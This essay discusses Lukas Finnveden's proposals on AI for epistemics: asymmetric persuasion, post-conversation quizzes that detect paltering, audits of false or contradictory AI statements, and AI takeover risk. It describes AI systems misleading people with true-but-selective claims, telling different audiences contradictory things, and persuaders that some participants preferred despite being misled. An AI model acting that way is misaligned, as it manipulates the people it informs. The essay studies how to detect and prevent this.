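A tool can change people's minds without helping them understand anything. In Forethought's *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (2024), Lukas Finnveden uses the term "asymmetric persuasion" for the desirable case, where an AI is much better at persuading people of true things than of things in general. He warns that it is easier to measure whether an AI has persuaded someone than whether its claim was true. Developers who train on the easier measure will tend to get an AI that wins agreement whether or not its claims are true.

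In 2024 he could cite a test in which models seemed significantly better at persuading people of true claims than of false ones. The later experiments suggest that this doesn't hold in general, which makes his proposals for deliberately creating this asymmetry more important.

One proposal is to quiz people after they talk to an AI, using questions related to the conversation. If they do worse than they otherwise would, the AI may be misleading them. This could catch paltering (misleading people with true statements), which claim-by-claim fact-checking misses. Suppose an AI tells parents about ten real cases of harm from a vaccine. The parents will do well if the quiz asks about those cases, but if it asks how many children in a million suffer such harm, their answers may be far too high.

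By this standard, the fundraising AI only showed that it could get people to give. It may have taught them something about the charity, but we can't tell that from the size of the donations. A debate with verified quotations, or an argument broken into steps that people can spot-check, does more to help people judge the argument for themselves. Finnveden also wants independent evaluators to publish how often each AI makes false statements and whether it tells different audiences contradictory things. He would consider outlawing such contradictions, as well as payments to make an AI favour the payer. But he warns that a law against false statements could become a political weapon, since someone has to decide what is false.

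People might not want tools that tell them they are wrong. It is a bad sign that some of the participants preferred the model that misled them, and that few institutions use forecasting methods with good track records. Finnveden thinks institutions have not adopted these methods mostly because professional cultures change slowly. He expects AI forecasters to spread more easily because people already score AI systems numerically.

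He is also fairly hopeful about people's motives. He thinks they often choose the truth when the choice is clear enough, but that ambiguity lets them believe what they like while still thinking of themselves as truth-seekers. As in Alexander's parable of the psychiatrist, rivals may accept a method while each expects it to support their views. They may oppose it once they know the results, so it is best to get their agreement beforehand. Groups with different politics could each test the AI, or train their own and see whether the answers agree.

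Finnveden thinks most of the risk of human extinction or an AI takeover comes from mistakes, because few powerful people want either. He says he would more than halve his estimate of the chance of an AI takeover if he expected people to judge that risk reasonably. This is one person's estimate, and better judgement won't stop someone who wants a catastrophe, but the estimate is still a reason to study soon which kinds of argument lead people towards the truth. Researchers can test AI forecasters on past events, but they can't make human volunteers forget what happened. Experiments on how people respond to AI advice about the future therefore have to wait for events to settle the questions, so each year of delay in starting them leaves fewer results to learn from before the most important decisions.
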